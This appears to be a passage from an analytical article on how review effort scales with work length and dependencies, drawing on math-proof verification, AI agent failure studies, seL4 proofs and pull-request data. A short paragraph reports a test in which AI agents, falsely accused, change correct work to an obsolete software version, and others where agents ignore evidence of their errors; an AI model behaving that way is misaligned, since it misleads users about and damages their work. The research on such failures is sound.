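| B | 5.2 | 17.6 | × 3.4 |
| C | 5.2 | 17.6 | × 3.4 |

Most 24-step pieces of work contain no errors, which pulls these averages down. When there is at least one native error, an average of about 13 steps are wrong in layouts B and C, compared with three in layout A.

However, an error in one step doesn't always make later steps wrong. Someone who writes x = −3 instead of x = 3 still gets x² = 9, and an author sometimes notices an earlier mistake and corrects it. Suppose each dependency independently has a 10% chance of not passing on an error. The average for layout B then falls from 5.2 wrong steps to 2.9, and doubling the chain's length raises it to 6.9. In much longer chains, the number of wrong steps grows linearly with length, because each error affects only about ten steps.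 The average for layout C falls only to 5.1, because a step with several wrong premises is right only if none of them passes on its error. Layouts B and C have the same propagation cost, even though errors are much more persistent in C.

A 10% chance of repairing an earlier error may be too high an estimate for AI systems. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) measured how often models working in sequence repaired errors from earlier stages. Repair rates ranged from 1.3% to 10%, depending on the model and its role, and the models made correct work wrong at rates of 0.25% to 1.9%.

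The assumption that native errors are independent is also doubtful. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that language models were more likely to make a mistake when their context contained their own earlier mistakes, and that larger models were no less prone to this. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect disappears when models reason at length before answering, as current ones usually do. If errors do cluster, then for the same average number of errors, more pieces of work have none and the rest have more each.

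### Stopping, listing and repairing

The extra review time an error causes depends on what the reviewer has to deliver. The figures below are counts of checks and apply to a reviewer who has the premises at hand and recognises every native error.

A reviewer who only has to accept or reject the work can stop at the first error. For 24 steps, the average number of checks is

1 + 0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98^23 = (1 − 0.98^24) / 0.02 ≈ 19.2

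A reviewer who stops at the first error makes 31.0 checks on average for 48 steps, and the average never exceeds 50 however long the work is. Errors shorten this kind of review and make the number of checks grow more slowly than the work, but only because long work nearly always fails. Work of 240 steps would pass less than 1% of the time, and accepting it would still take all 240 checks. Dependencies don't affect these numbers if the reviewer accepts or rejects the work as a whole. If the modules are separate, though, the reviewer can judge each one on its own. Reviewing the chains of layout A this way takes 23.3 checks on average, and the reviewer can accept an average of 5.5 of the six chains.

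A reviewer who has to list every error must continue after finding the first, judging each later step as if its premises were right. This takes n checks for n steps, whether they form a chain or separate modules. To find the inherited errors, the reviewer then follows the dependencies forward from each native error, looking at each dependency at most once. The time needed to list every error therefore grows linearly with the number of steps in both layouts.

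Judging a step as if its premises were right can be awkward. A wrong sign may turn an equation into one with no solutions, and the author may then spend ten steps on a problem that the correct version doesn't have. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this difficulty by counting any step derived from a mistake as wrong, as mathematics competitions do. Under this rule, experts marked 780 of 1,860 steps in AI-written solutions as incorrect. This is the right count for someone deciding which results to use, but it can be much larger than the number of mistakes the author has to fix.

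Approving a repaired version takes the most checks. Suppose the reviewer goes through a whole chain, the author corrects the first error and redoes everything after it, and the reviewer then checks all the redone steps. Each redone step again has a 2% chance of a native error, and the process continues until a version passes. The work goes back to the author because of any given step 0.02/0.98 = 1/49 times on average. Each time, the reviewer has to check that step and all the later ones again, so the average number of checks is

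n + (1/49) · n(n + 1)/2

The number of checks grows quadratically for long chains, even though no step has more than one premise. If the steps are in separate chains of four, each chain needs 4 + 10/49, or about 4.2, checks, so the total grows linearly with the number of steps.

| Review task | Single chain, 24 steps | Single chain, 48 steps | Chains of four, 24 steps | Chains of four, 48 steps |
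|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject the whole | 19.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 | 31.0 |
| List every error | 24 | 48 | 24 | 48 |
| Approve a repaired version, reviewing everything each time | 30.1 | 72.0 | 25.2 | 50.4 |
| Approve a repaired version, stopping at each error | 24.5 | 49.0 | 24.5 | 49.0 |

The difference is small at these lengths but becomes large in longer work. A single chain of 480 steps needs about 2,800 checks, almost six per step, while the same number of steps split into chains of four needs about 500.

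A reviewer can avoid the quadratic growth by stopping at each error, waiting for the correction and continuing from there, as in the last row of the table. They then never check a step that the author is about to redo. With separate chains, this means sending the work back more often, because an author who received the full list of errors could correct several chains at once. It doesn't in a single chain, where each correction replaces everything after it anyway. Stopping also requires the reviewer to be present while the author works, or the author to be still available during the review, and neither is guaranteed with long work.

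Some repairs don't affect later steps. If a lemma is true but its proof is faulty, a new proof requires no rechecking elsewhere. The extra work depends on whether the repair changes the lemma's statement, which acts like a module's interface. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later announced an error, including examples of both outcomes. One author corrected a calculation in a lemma and reported that the main results were unchanged. Another found that a faulty lemma affected the main result, and no longer knew whether that result was true.

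A reviewer's false alarm can also introduce a new error that spreads to later steps, if it leads the agent to change work that was right. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests how AI agents respond to false accusations. In one task, the agent has correctly updated the software that a project runs on, and a supposed contract then requires the obsolete version. If the agent complies, every later build uses the wrong version.

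### Experiments with explicit premises

A reviewer with a list of each step's premises can find inherited errors mostly by tracing which steps depend on wrong ones. Mukherjee and colleagues tested how much such a list helps language models find errors. They divide native errors into mathematical errors, such as a miscalculation, and logical inconsistencies, where a step doesn't follow from its premises. They call inherited errors *accumulation errors*. In their method, a model first checks each step's calculation alone, then checks whether the step follows from its premises. An algorithm follows the dependencies and marks a valid step as an accumulation error if any of its premises is wrong.

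The test problems came from four collections, ranging from school arithmetic to competition mathematics. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the solutions. The researchers sampled 50 solutions with the right final answer and 50 with a wrong one. They also used GPT-4o to insert errors into correct solutions and adjust the later steps to match. Another model, o1-preview, labelled the premises and errors. Two of the researchers inspected 71 samples and disagreed with four of the premise labels and five of the error labels.

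Models had to find a step's premises before they could use them. When asked for all of a step's premises at once, Llama 3.1 70B found about 97% of them, but 19% to 30% of the steps it named were not premises. Missing a premise is worse than naming an extra one, because the step then can't be verified, while an extra premise only adds reading. Asking about each pair of steps separately gave less precise answers, often because the model counted indirect dependencies as direct ones.

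The next table gives the share of steps that two models classified correctly in wrong solutions to the school problems.

| Type of step | Llama 3.1 70B, whole solution so far | Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | GPT-4o, whole solution so far | GPT-4o, premises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 97% | 89% | 96% | 94% |
| Native error | 61% | 75% | 48% | 55% |
| Inherited error | 12% | 58% | 13% | 45% |

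The improvement was largest for inherited errors, but the comparison is somewhat uneven. The model had to identify inherited errors itself when given the whole solution, whereas the algorithm deduced them from the model's verdicts on earlier steps when the model was given only the premises. The smaller improvement for native errors is better evidence that irrelevant text makes checking harder. The models also raised more false alarms when given only the premises, and one false alarm makes every step that depends on the flagged step look like an inherited error.

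Barkallah and colleagues had a model rewrite each proof as modules with stated premises and conclusions, and then check each module assuming that the ones it used were right. In one solution, an earlier result established only that a set could not contain both d and −d. A later lemma used it as if it showed that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, which is a stronger claim. The checker found the gap by comparing the two statements, without going through the rest of the proof.

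On Pandit and colleagues' 200 solutions, the modular method and an ordinary check of the whole proof both found about 90% of the wrong steps after eight attempts, but the modular method flagged 28% fewer correct steps. The average length of text per check did not grow with proof length. With a stronger model and 16 research-level proofs, the modular method found 66% of the errors in one attempt and the ordinary check found 54%, with about the same proportion of false alarms. That test included only 24 errors, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. In the papers with known errors, both methods missed roughly 40% of the errors after eight attempts, although the modular method missed fewer.

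Liu and colleagues used dependency graphs to find the root cause of a wrong final answer, which they defined as the first wrong step whose premises are all correct. They asked a model each sub-question ten times for every combination of its earlier answers, and estimated its confidence at each step from how often it gave each answer. When the final answer was wrong, the intermediate step with the lowest confidence was the root cause 70% of the time. The questions needed only two to four steps, though, so even a random guess would often have been right.

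Mistakes in the graph made this method less accurate. On 446 questions for which a model had drawn a valid but partly wrong graph, final answers scored 59.9, compared with 65.7 with the correct graph. (The score, out of 100, measures how closely the words of an answer match the right one.) Even with correct graphs, the method did worse than ordinary repeated sampling on questions of four steps, though it did better on those of two or three. Liu and colleagues suggest that wrong intermediate answers become premises for later ones, which is the same mechanism as in layout B.

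### Error cascades in AI agents

The best evidence on longer work comes from the records of AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions and reading the results. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents, with a median length of 27 steps. The error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7. By about step 12 the run was past saving, meaning only that the agent never recovered afterwards. The first visible sign of trouble appeared around step 16.

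In one run, the agent tried to enter a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built an entire website in the wrong place, and nothing looked wrong until it tried to save the result at step 23. Each step in between was reasonable if the agent was in the right folder, so a reviewer who accepted that assumption would have passed them all. The reviewer would have caught the error only by checking whether the command at step 2 had worked. False assumptions of this kind were the largest cause of failure, at 31%.

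Errors began similarly early in a study of teams of agents. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs, and the median error began 18% of the way through. Errors appear early partly because both studies looked for the first error that mattered, and because agents often keep working long after a run has failed, which lengthens the run and so lowers the percentage.

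Wang and colleagues also found that 72% of the runs contained evidence against the error before the failure became visible, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. No response removed the error in any of the 95 runs. These results are poor partly because the sample excludes successful runs. In Zhao and colleagues' data, agents in 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error, typically within five steps. Agents in failed runs often tried to recover too, but in 24% of those runs they mainly repaired the wrong problem, for a median of 21 further steps.

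Adding agents to check the work doesn't necessarily stop an error from spreading. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted one error in each of six systems of cooperating agents. In five of them, including some with designated reviewers, every agent eventually adopted the error. When the agents worked in a chain, the error spread one stage at a time. When agents received it from several others, the repetitions reinforced each other, much as several wrong premises do in layout C.

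### How long people take to find the errors

A person who starts from the visible failure has to work backwards through the run. The annotators in *CodeTracer* (2026) asked at each point which earlier decision had led to the problem, until they reached a step with no error before it. Two annotators working independently agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). Models often stop tracing too soon. In *AgentTrace* (2026), 47% of a language model's wrong diagnoses named the step where the error became visible. Models can also disagree about the origin. In *ReCast* (2026), three strong models tried to identify the root cause of 1,496 failed runs, and all three agreed on only 766.

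Three studies reported how much time people spent on this kind of review. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked three experts to find the earliest decisive error in each of 184 failed runs. An error was decisive if correcting it and adjusting the later steps to match would have made the run succeed, so the experts had to imagine a repaired run. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had annotators list every error in 148 agent runs, and the annotators found 841. Pandit and colleagues' experts judged every step of the mathematical solutions.

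| Study | Task | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues | Find the earliest decisive error in an agent run | 27 minutes per run |
| Deshpande and colleagues | List every error in an agent run | 30–40 minutes per run |
| Pandit and colleagues | Judge every step of a mathematical solution | 2.5 hours per solution, or 16 minutes per step |

The first and third figures are the total hours divided by the number of items, and they include time spent reviewing the annotations. The mathematical solutions averaged only nine steps but took about five times as long as the agent runs, probably because the experts had to check every inference.

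The annotators of the agent runs in *TRAIL* can't have read everything. The raw records averaged between about 290,000 and 620,000 tokens (words or parts of words), depending on the type of task, and reading even 290,000 tokens at normal speed would take more than ten hours. Much of that text is probably repetition and formatting, but the annotators may have missed some errors. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) criticises the annotations for marking related errors in inconsistent places and using overlapping categories.

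These totals can't give an exponent for how review time grows with length, because they don't separate long items from short ones. They also cover only finding errors. The annotators never had to check a corrected version, and that task is where a long chain needs the most extra checks.

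## What measurements of formal verification and code review show

Estimating an exponent for review time requires data on work of many lengths, all checked to the same standard. In *formal verification*, people prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, and a computer accepts the proof only if every step is valid, so nobody can save time on a long proof by being less careful. In code review, the reviewer decides when they have seen enough, so a change that is ten times as long may get ten times as much attention or hardly any more. In some large verification projects, effort seems to grow roughly with the square of size, while code review time grows much more slowly than the code. The difference in standards probably explains much of this gap.

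### Statement size and proof size

The best evidence comes from seL4, an operating-system kernel (the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart) with about 10,000 lines of C code. Its developers wrote the proofs in Isabelle, a program that fills in the routine details of a person's argument and checks the result. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) reports that the proofs total more than 600,000 lines.

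In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) looked for an early sign of how long software verification proofs would become. They analysed 15,018 lemmas, with about 215,000 lines of proof, from four parts of the seL4 verification and two other software projects. Matichuk (2018) describes the method and results in more detail in *Automation for Proof Engineering*.

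The *statement size* of a lemma is the number of different definitions needed to state it, including those it relies on indirectly. Its *proof size* is the number of lines needed to state and prove it, including any earlier lemmas from the same project that the proof uses. For example, a 3-line lemma that relies on an 11-line lemma has a proof size of 14. For each project, the researchers fitted a quadratic curve relating proof size to statement size, and measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in proof size that the curve accounts for.

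R² ranged from 0.154 to 0.845. The lowest value came from InfoFlow, the proof that seL4 keeps information confidential. Many of its lemmas had a statement size of about 2,000 but a very short proof, because their statements referred to the kernel's entire specification even though the facts were general and didn't depend on it. The researchers therefore also calculated an *idealised* statement size, which leaves out definitions the proof never uses. This improved the fit in all six projects.

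| Project | Subject of the proof | Lemmas | R², all definitions | R², idealised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AInvs | Facts about seL4 that must always stay true | 2,790 | 0.845 | 0.937 |
| Refine | Agreement between two specifications of seL4 | 4,143 | 0.724 | 0.799 |
| Access | No change to data in seL4 without permission | 724 | 0.735 | 0.889 |
| InfoFlow | Confidentiality in seL4 | 1,665 | 0.154 | 0.730 |
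| JinjaThreads | A version of the Java language | 5,215 | 0.457 | 0.694 |
| SATSolverVerification | A program that solves logical formulas | 481 | 0.798 | 0.802 |

In the fitted curve for AInvs, doubling the number of definitions from 400 to 800 lengthens the proof from about 5,300 lines to 24,300, a factor of 4.6. In the curve for Refine, the same change lengthens the proof by a factor of 3.5. Both factors are close to the four that purely quadratic growth would give. Straight lines and exponential curves fitted much worse, and cubic curves fitted only slightly better.

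Some of the improvement from the idealised measure may come from how the measure is defined. A short proof tends to use few definitions, so removing unused definitions makes the statement smaller where the proof is short. This isn't a serious problem for the main result, because four of the six projects had an R² above 0.7 on the original measure. But the InfoFlow result is weaker than its idealised R² suggests, because its fitted curve gives negative proof lengths for statements with between about 90 and 370 definitions.

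A more important limitation is that both measures count everything a lemma depends on. The final theorem in AInvs has a proof size of 32,214 lines, which includes the proofs of the other 2,789 lemmas. The data points therefore overlap heavily, and the curve describes how a single project grew more than it describes how separate projects of different sizes compare. But counting this way doesn't by itself produce quadratic growth. If each step of layout B, the single chain, added one definition and one line of proof, both sizes would rise by one at every step and their relationship would be linear.

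### Properties that involve the whole program

Matichuk attributes the quadratic growth to the kernel's invariants, which have to stay true whichever feature is running. Because the features use and modify the same data, someone has to check every invariant against every feature. Ten invariants and ten features need 100 checks, and twenty of each need 400.

If the program grew to twenty features but still had only ten invariants, it would need 200 checks, and the growth would be linear. The explanation therefore requires the number of invariants to rise with the amount of code. This is much like the assumption that coupling grows with length, because each new feature has to respect more invariants than the one before. It seems plausible for a kernel, where a new feature often brings new data that must stay consistent with the rest. In a program that had to satisfy one fixed safety rule, the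 number of checks would grow only linearly.

Dependence on shared data also explains why Heiser doubts that modules would make seL4 much easier to verify. In *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, he points out that the difficulty of proving an invariant depends on how much data can affect a piece of code and how much other code can change that data. A *microkernel* such as seL4 keeps only the functions that can't run safely outside the kernel, and Heiser jokingly describes it as what remains "when you pull all the easy bits out". He reports that much of the verification effort went into invariants covering the whole system. Splitting the code into separate files would still leave most of those invariants to prove.

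The quadratic result is therefore strongest for work that resembles layout C, in which every step uses all the earlier ones. Matichuk also expects it to hold most consistently for invariants of non-modular programs. It doesn't hold for formal proofs in general. In *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*, Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues repeated the analysis on a public collection of 215 Isabelle projects. Even on the idealised measure, about half had an R² below 0.5 or too few lemmas to analyse. Only about 50 had an R² above 0.7, and the best fits were mainly for software verification.

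The poor fit in the other projects doesn't show that proof size grows linearly there. In one, almost every lemma mentions the definition of the same formal language, so nearly all have the same statement size, however long their proofs are. Blanchette and colleagues concluded that statement size was too coarse a measure for that project. Even among the projects with the best fits, the coefficient of the squared term ranged from 0.07 to 21.29, so a curve fitted to one project can't predict the length of proofs in another, even if both are quadratic.

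Comparing whole systems avoids the problem of overlapping lemmas, but there are very few to compare. Heiser lists sizes for three systems whose developers wrote the proofs largely by hand. The seL4 figures cover its original verification and exclude automatically generated proofs, so they are much lower than the later total.

| System | Lines of code | Lines of specification | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
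| seL4 | 8,500 | 4,900 | 165,000 |
| CertiKOS | 6,500 | 1,400 | 95,000 |
| SeKVM | 3,800 | 1,700 | 24,000 |

seL4's specification is 2.9 times as long as SeKVM's, and its proof is 6.9 times as long. From these two systems alone, proof length would grow as specification length to the power of about 1.8. But CertiKOS has a shorter specification than SeKVM and a proof four times as long, so the three systems don't follow any simple curve. Their developers also used different tools and proved different properties.

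### Hours spent writing proofs

Lines of proof are a useful measure of effort only if a line takes about the same time in small and large projects. *Productivity for proof engineering* (Staples, Jeffery and colleagues, 2014) compared size with effort in nine projects related to seL4 and found a strong linear relationship between lines of proof and person-weeks, both for whole projects and for individual people. Klein and colleagues give an R² of 0.914 for the projects and 0.93 for 24 individual contributions.

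Together with the earlier result, this suggests that effort grows with the square of statement size. Klein and colleagues draw that conclusion cautiously, because the studies didn't measure exactly the same material. If the pattern continued, a program ten times as long as seL4 would need a hundred times as much proof. Matichuk estimates that this proof would be tens of millions of lines long.

The linear relationship suggests that larger proofs took more effort because there was more to prove. If people had spent more and more time recovering forgotten results as the proofs grew, each line should have taken longer in the larger projects. The model of a reviewer with trusted notes predicts the linear relationship, because Isabelle keeps every proved lemma and lets people reuse it without re-deriving it. With only nine projects, though, a small rise in the time per line could easily go unnoticed.

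All of these figures measure the work of writing proofs rather than reviewing them. Isabelle checks the steps, so a person who trusts it needs to review only the specification and the assumptions. For the original seL4 proof, that means reading about 4,900 lines of specification instead of 165,000 lines of proof. Klein and colleagues also found that specification length rises linearly with code length, at least among seL4's functions. The time needed to read the specification may therefore be roughly linear in the length of the code, although the reviewer still has to judge whether the parts of the specification together describe what users want.

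The quadratic result is more relevant to a reviewer who has no machine-checked proof but wants nearly the same certainty. They would have to consider the same combinations of invariants and features. They could skip many details that Isabelle requires, and they wouldn't have to invent the arguments if the author had explained them. These differences would greatly reduce the time needed, but they wouldn't obviously reduce the exponent.

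Changes to a verified program show the effect of dependencies more directly. Klein and colleagues report that during the original verification of seL4, one change to less than 5% of the code required people to rework 17% of the proof. More isolated changes affected less of the proof. The number of proofs that rely on the changed code therefore seems to matter more than the length of the change. Similarly, when a reviewer has to approve a corrected version of a long chain of steps, the number of steps that rely on the correction seems to matter more than its length.

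### Pull-request size and time to merge

Most software has no formal proof, and programmers rely on each other to read the code. On GitHub, the code-sharing site, someone proposes a change by submitting a *pull request*, which other people usually review before merging it into the project. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi, 2022) analysed 826,259 of 845,316 pull requests collected from 100 popular projects, comparing the number of changed lines with the time between submission and merging.

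Kudrjavets and colleagues compared the size of code changes with their time to merge using *Spearman's correlation*, which is 1 if longer changes always took longer and 0 if there was no tendency either way. It was 0.26 overall and between 0.20 and 0.37 for each of ten programming languages. It was similarly weak for another 401,790 reviews on two other review systems. They conclude that size and time to merge are unrelated, which seems too strong, since the correlation was positive in every group. Earlier studies that they cite had conflicting results. In one of them, on the Linux kernel, larger changes took longer to review but not longer to become part of the kernel.

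The Linux result suggests that time to merge isn't a good measure of review time. Time to merge is calendar time, so it includes waiting for a reviewer, discussing the change, revising it and running tests. The median pull request changed 22 lines and took about 17 hours to merge. In an earlier study of code review, Kemerer and Paulk suggested a rate of 200 lines an hour. Reading 22 lines at that rate takes about seven minutes.

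Waiting takes up so much of the total time that even quadratic growth in review time wouldn't be noticeable. Three-quarters of the pull requests had at most 101 lines, and reading 101 lines at the same rate takes half an hour. If review time instead grew with the square of length, starting from seven minutes for 22 lines, 101 lines would take about 2.3 hours. Both times are short compared with 17 hours. Making a change smaller therefore probably won't get it merged much sooner, but the data provide very little information about how long a careful review takes.

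Many of the largest changes also don't need careful reading throughout. Kudrjavets and colleagues examined a random sample of 100 unusually large pull requests and found that only 31 consisted mainly of new code. Another 25 were major reorganisations, such as moving or renaming code, and 12 copied existing changes to another version of the program. A reviewer can approve a change that renames one function in 500 places without checking each one separately. Measured by line count, this is long work, although most of its steps are the same.

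### Less attention to longer changes

*Investigating the effectiveness of peer code review in distributed software development* (Witter dos Santos and Nunes, 2018) analysed 8,329 reviews from a single company's project to build an operating system for network equipment. Changes of 601–800 lines took about twice as many days to review as changes of 61–80 lines, so duration grew roughly as length to the power of 0.3. A linear model based on length explained only 2.9% of the variation in duration.

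The share of invited reviewers who took part fell as changes got longer. The number of comments per 100 lines also fell, up to a length of about 600 lines, and then levelled off. This second decline is partly a result of the researchers counting each vote to accept or reject a change as a comment. A reviewer who approves 100 lines without commenting adds one comment per 100 lines, while one who does the same for 1,000 lines adds 0.1. The fall in participation is better evidence because the researchers didn't use the length of the change to calculate it.

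One developer in an accompanying survey suggested that reviews would get shorter once changes passed a certain length. Witter dos Santos and Nunes found this in their data for changes of more than 3,000 lines. A careful reviewer could finish a very long change quickly if it only moved code around. Otherwise, the shorter times probably mean that reviewers were reading less of the code.

Reviewers' attention also seems to decline during a single review. The paper *First Come First Served* examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects. A reanalysis of its data in the blog post *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* found that 69% had no review comments. Among pull requests with at least one comment and fewer than ten files, each file received about 16% fewer comments than the one before it. At that rate, the fifth file gets half as many comments as the first. Doubling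 the number of files from four to eight increases total comments by only about 50%, if the files are otherwise alike.

The model behind the 16% figure explained only 36% of the variation, and its author describes it as a rough guide. A fall in comments also doesn't prove that reviewers were less careful. They might mention a repeated mistake only where it first appears, or the later files might be less important. (Files containing tests received half as many comments as other files.)

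The researchers who collected the pull requests therefore also ran an experiment in which they asked 102 people to review five files. They planted one mistake in the first file and another in the last, and randomly varied which mistake came first. People were more likely to find the mistake in the first file. Being first improved the chance of detection about as much as three years of Java experience did. But in the *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* analysis, position and experience together explained almost none of the variation in whether reviewers found the mistakes. The effect of position is probably real, but other differences between reviewers or between reviews mattered much more.

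### How a short review can hide missed defects

Suppose a reviewer reads 200 lines an hour and each pass finds half of the remaining defects. In two hours, the reviewer can read a 200-line change twice and find 75% of its defects. If the reviewer spends only twice as long on a 2,000-line change, as in the industrial study, those four hours are enough to read the first 800 lines once. That pass finds half of the defects in those lines, or 20% of the total if the defects are evenly spread.

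If a reviewer spends two hours on 200 lines of code and four hours on 2,000 lines, measuring only hours gives an exponent of 0.3, because review time doubles while the code becomes ten times as long. But if finding 75% of the defects takes two hours for the shorter code and 20 hours for the longer code, the exponent at that fixed standard is 1. If dependencies made the required time grow quadratically, the longer code would need 200 hours, but the reviewer might still stop after four. A reported time of four hours is therefore consistent with linear growth, quadratic growth and many other rates.

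The 50 developers in the earlier working-memory experiment behaved much like this imaginary reviewer when they reviewed large changes. The experiment could measure effectiveness because the researchers knew about a set of defects in advance. The studies of ordinary pull requests had no such list, so they counted comments, and a reviewer can write many comments about style while missing the one serious mistake.

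### Size, familiarity, queues and stakes

Dependencies are one possible reason for long reviews and missed defects, and length itself is another. Someone checking a thousand unrelated invoices would probably also become tired and less careful towards the end. The effect of file position helps explain why reviewers fail to maintain a fixed standard on long work, but it isn't evidence for the argument about dependencies, because it could occur even if the files didn't depend on one another.

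Queues clearly affect calendar time. Kudrjavets and colleagues found that projects owned by Apple, Facebook, Microsoft and Square had larger pull requests than other projects (a median of 43 lines compared with 20) but merged them sooner (after a median of 14 hours compared with 17). The researchers think that deadlines and performance targets give companies' reviewers a stronger reason to act quickly. In the project that Witter dos Santos and Nunes studied, reviews took longer when they involved people from more teams or more cities. The likely causes include different priorities and difficulty reaching agreement, neither of which is much evidence of how many hours reviewers spent reading.

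Reviewers' familiarity with the code probably affects the hours more directly. Witter dos Santos and Nunes cite a study by Bosu and colleagues in which the quality of reviewers' comments improved during their first year at a company and then levelled off. Experienced reviewers may already know which distant parts of the program a change could affect, and so spend less time on the same dependencies. Bosu and colleagues also found that in some projects, the share of useful comments was 10% lower for changes to 40 files than for changes to one. Changes to 40 files usually have more lines and more connections, so size, coupling or unfamiliar code could explain the difference.

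The consequences of a mistake also influence how carefully people check. A research programme used seL4 to protect an optionally piloted helicopter from cyberattack, where errors could be very dangerous. Klein and colleagues estimate that verifying seL4 cost about five times as much as ordinary good-quality engineering of similar software. Most pull requests don't justify that much effort. The stakes therefore help explain why the people verifying seL4 accepted quadratic growth in effort while pull request reviewers approved long changes after little discussion, even if both kinds of work had similar dependencies.

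### Reviewing code written by AI

The pull-request studies date from 2022 or earlier, when people still wrote most of the code under review, so their results may not fully apply to AI-written code. A person who writes a change usually remembers why they made it and can tell the reviewer which other parts of the program they considered. An AI agent can also explain its change, but the reviewer may need to check whether the explanation is correct. If agents also wrote the surrounding code, there may be nobody on the team who knows it well enough to notice a hidden dependency.

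Queues will probably also grow, because agents can submit changes faster than a team can read them. Longer queues would increase calendar time without changing the hours each review needs. But they would put more pressure on reviewers to stop early, so reviewers could find a smaller share of defects even if the hours per change stayed the same.

A decline in attention could be especially harmful when someone reviews the record of an agent's work. In the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues examined, the decisive error typically came well before the first visible sign of trouble. A reviewer who reads carefully at first and then skims could accept an early false assumption and miss the later evidence against it.

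To measure how review time grows for AI-written code, researchers would need to record the time people actively spend reviewing, the number of lines and modules involved, and the share of known defects they find. Software can record the first two fairly easily, but the share of defects found is harder to measure because unnoticed defects don't appear in the records until they cause trouble. Researchers can solve this problem by planting defects, but only if these resemble the mistakes AI systems make.

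### Separating coupling from size

None of these studies varied coupling while keeping size fixed. The quadratic result for seL4 comes closest to measuring dependencies, because statement size includes every definition that a lemma relies on, directly or indirectly. But a lemma with a larger statement size is also about a larger part of the system. Witter dos Santos and Nunes measured the number of changed lines and suggested studying the number of dependent modules in future work.

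Klein and colleagues designed a programming language called Cogent, which restricts how parts of a program can share data. They used it to write a file system and proved two of its main operations correct. The proofs took about 0.69 person-months per 100 lines of Cogent, compared with 1.65 per 100 lines of C in seL4. This comparison doesn't isolate coupling either, but one reason for the difference was that Cogent already guaranteed that some data didn't overlap in memory, whereas the seL4 developers had to prove this themselves and then check it against the rest of the kernel.

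The saving from removing those proofs is consistent with the argument about dependencies. However, the two projects verified different programs in different languages, and the file-system proof was incomplete. Cogent also let people reason about simpler descriptions of the code, which would have saved time even if the number of dependencies had stayed the same. We also can't tell from the lower effort per 100 lines how quickly the total effort would rise in a larger file system.

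A direct experiment would need two designs of the same program, such as the ones Parnas compared, each in a short and a long version. Reviewers would look for the same kinds of planted defects in all four versions, and the researchers would record how long it took to find, say, 80% of them. The most useful comparison would be how much review time rises with length in each design, since one design might be harder to read at any length. Most real programs are less tightly coupled than layout C, so the difference between two realistic designs would probably be smaller than the difference between layouts A and C in the earlier model of a reviewer with notes. Detecting it would require many reviewers, because people differ greatly in how quickly and how well they review.

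## Reorganising work so that it can be checked in parts

Parnas's alternative design and Mozilla's redesign both made a program more modular without changing its basic purpose. The people who do the work therefore have some control, within limits set by the task, over how hard it is to check. However, many popular remedies don't change the dependencies between steps.

### What the task fixes and what its author can change

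Suppose a school wants to know whether any of 24 lessons clash, meaning that they overlap in time and need the same room or teacher. Any lesson could clash with any other, so a reviewer who compares them all has 276 pairs to consider, as many as layout C has premises. But the author could list the lessons by room, and within each room by starting time. If no lesson overlaps with the next one in its room, no two lessons in that room overlap at all. A second list, arranged by teacher, settles the rest. The reviewer then makes at most 46 comparisons, and for 48 lessons at most 94 instead of 1,128. (They also have to make sure that both lists include every lesson.)

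Other dependencies are part of the task itself, so reorganising the work doesn't remove them. The invariants of the seL4 kernel apply to every feature that can change the kernel's data, however its programmers divide the code into files. Even so, a requirement that involves every part of the work can sometimes be checked with little information from each. A company's budget depends on all its departments, but someone checking whether it exceeds a limit needs only one total from each.

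Authors can remove dependencies, hide them behind an interface, or display them more clearly. For example, twelve departments might convert dollar prices to euros in a company's spreadsheet, using a rate on another sheet. Asking suppliers for prices in euros removes the dependency on the rate. Converting every price on one sheet that guarantees amounts in euros hides the dependency, because reviewers of a department's budget can rely on the guarantee without looking at the rate. Highlighting the cells that use the rate only displays the dependency.

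In the earlier model of a reviewer with notes, checking a step takes five minutes and looking up each premise takes one. Removing dependencies reduces the number of lookups. Hiding dependencies makes each lookup shorter, and also reduces the number of lookups if one guarantee replaces several premises. A better display saves only the time spent searching. If it halved the time per lookup, reviewing layout C would take 258 minutes for 24 steps instead of 396, and 804 minutes for 48 steps instead of 1,368. Doubling the number of steps would still multiply the review time by 3.1.

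### An experiment on splitting code changes

Programmers often put unrelated changes into one pull request, which reviewers call a tangled change. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, Di Biase and colleagues (2019) tested whether separating them helps. They had 28 professional developers and graduate students review about 100 lines of changes to a small computer game. One change gave an enemy new behaviour, and the other moved code shared by all the enemies into one place. Half of the participants received both changes in one pull request, and half received them in two. The researchers had planted three defects, so each group of 14 could find at most 42, counting each reviewer's finds separately.

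The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if splitting had no effect.

| Outcome | One tangled pull request | Two separate pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Median review time | 13.9 minutes | 12.7 minutes | 0.66 |
| Median time to find the second defect | 3.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes | 0.17 |

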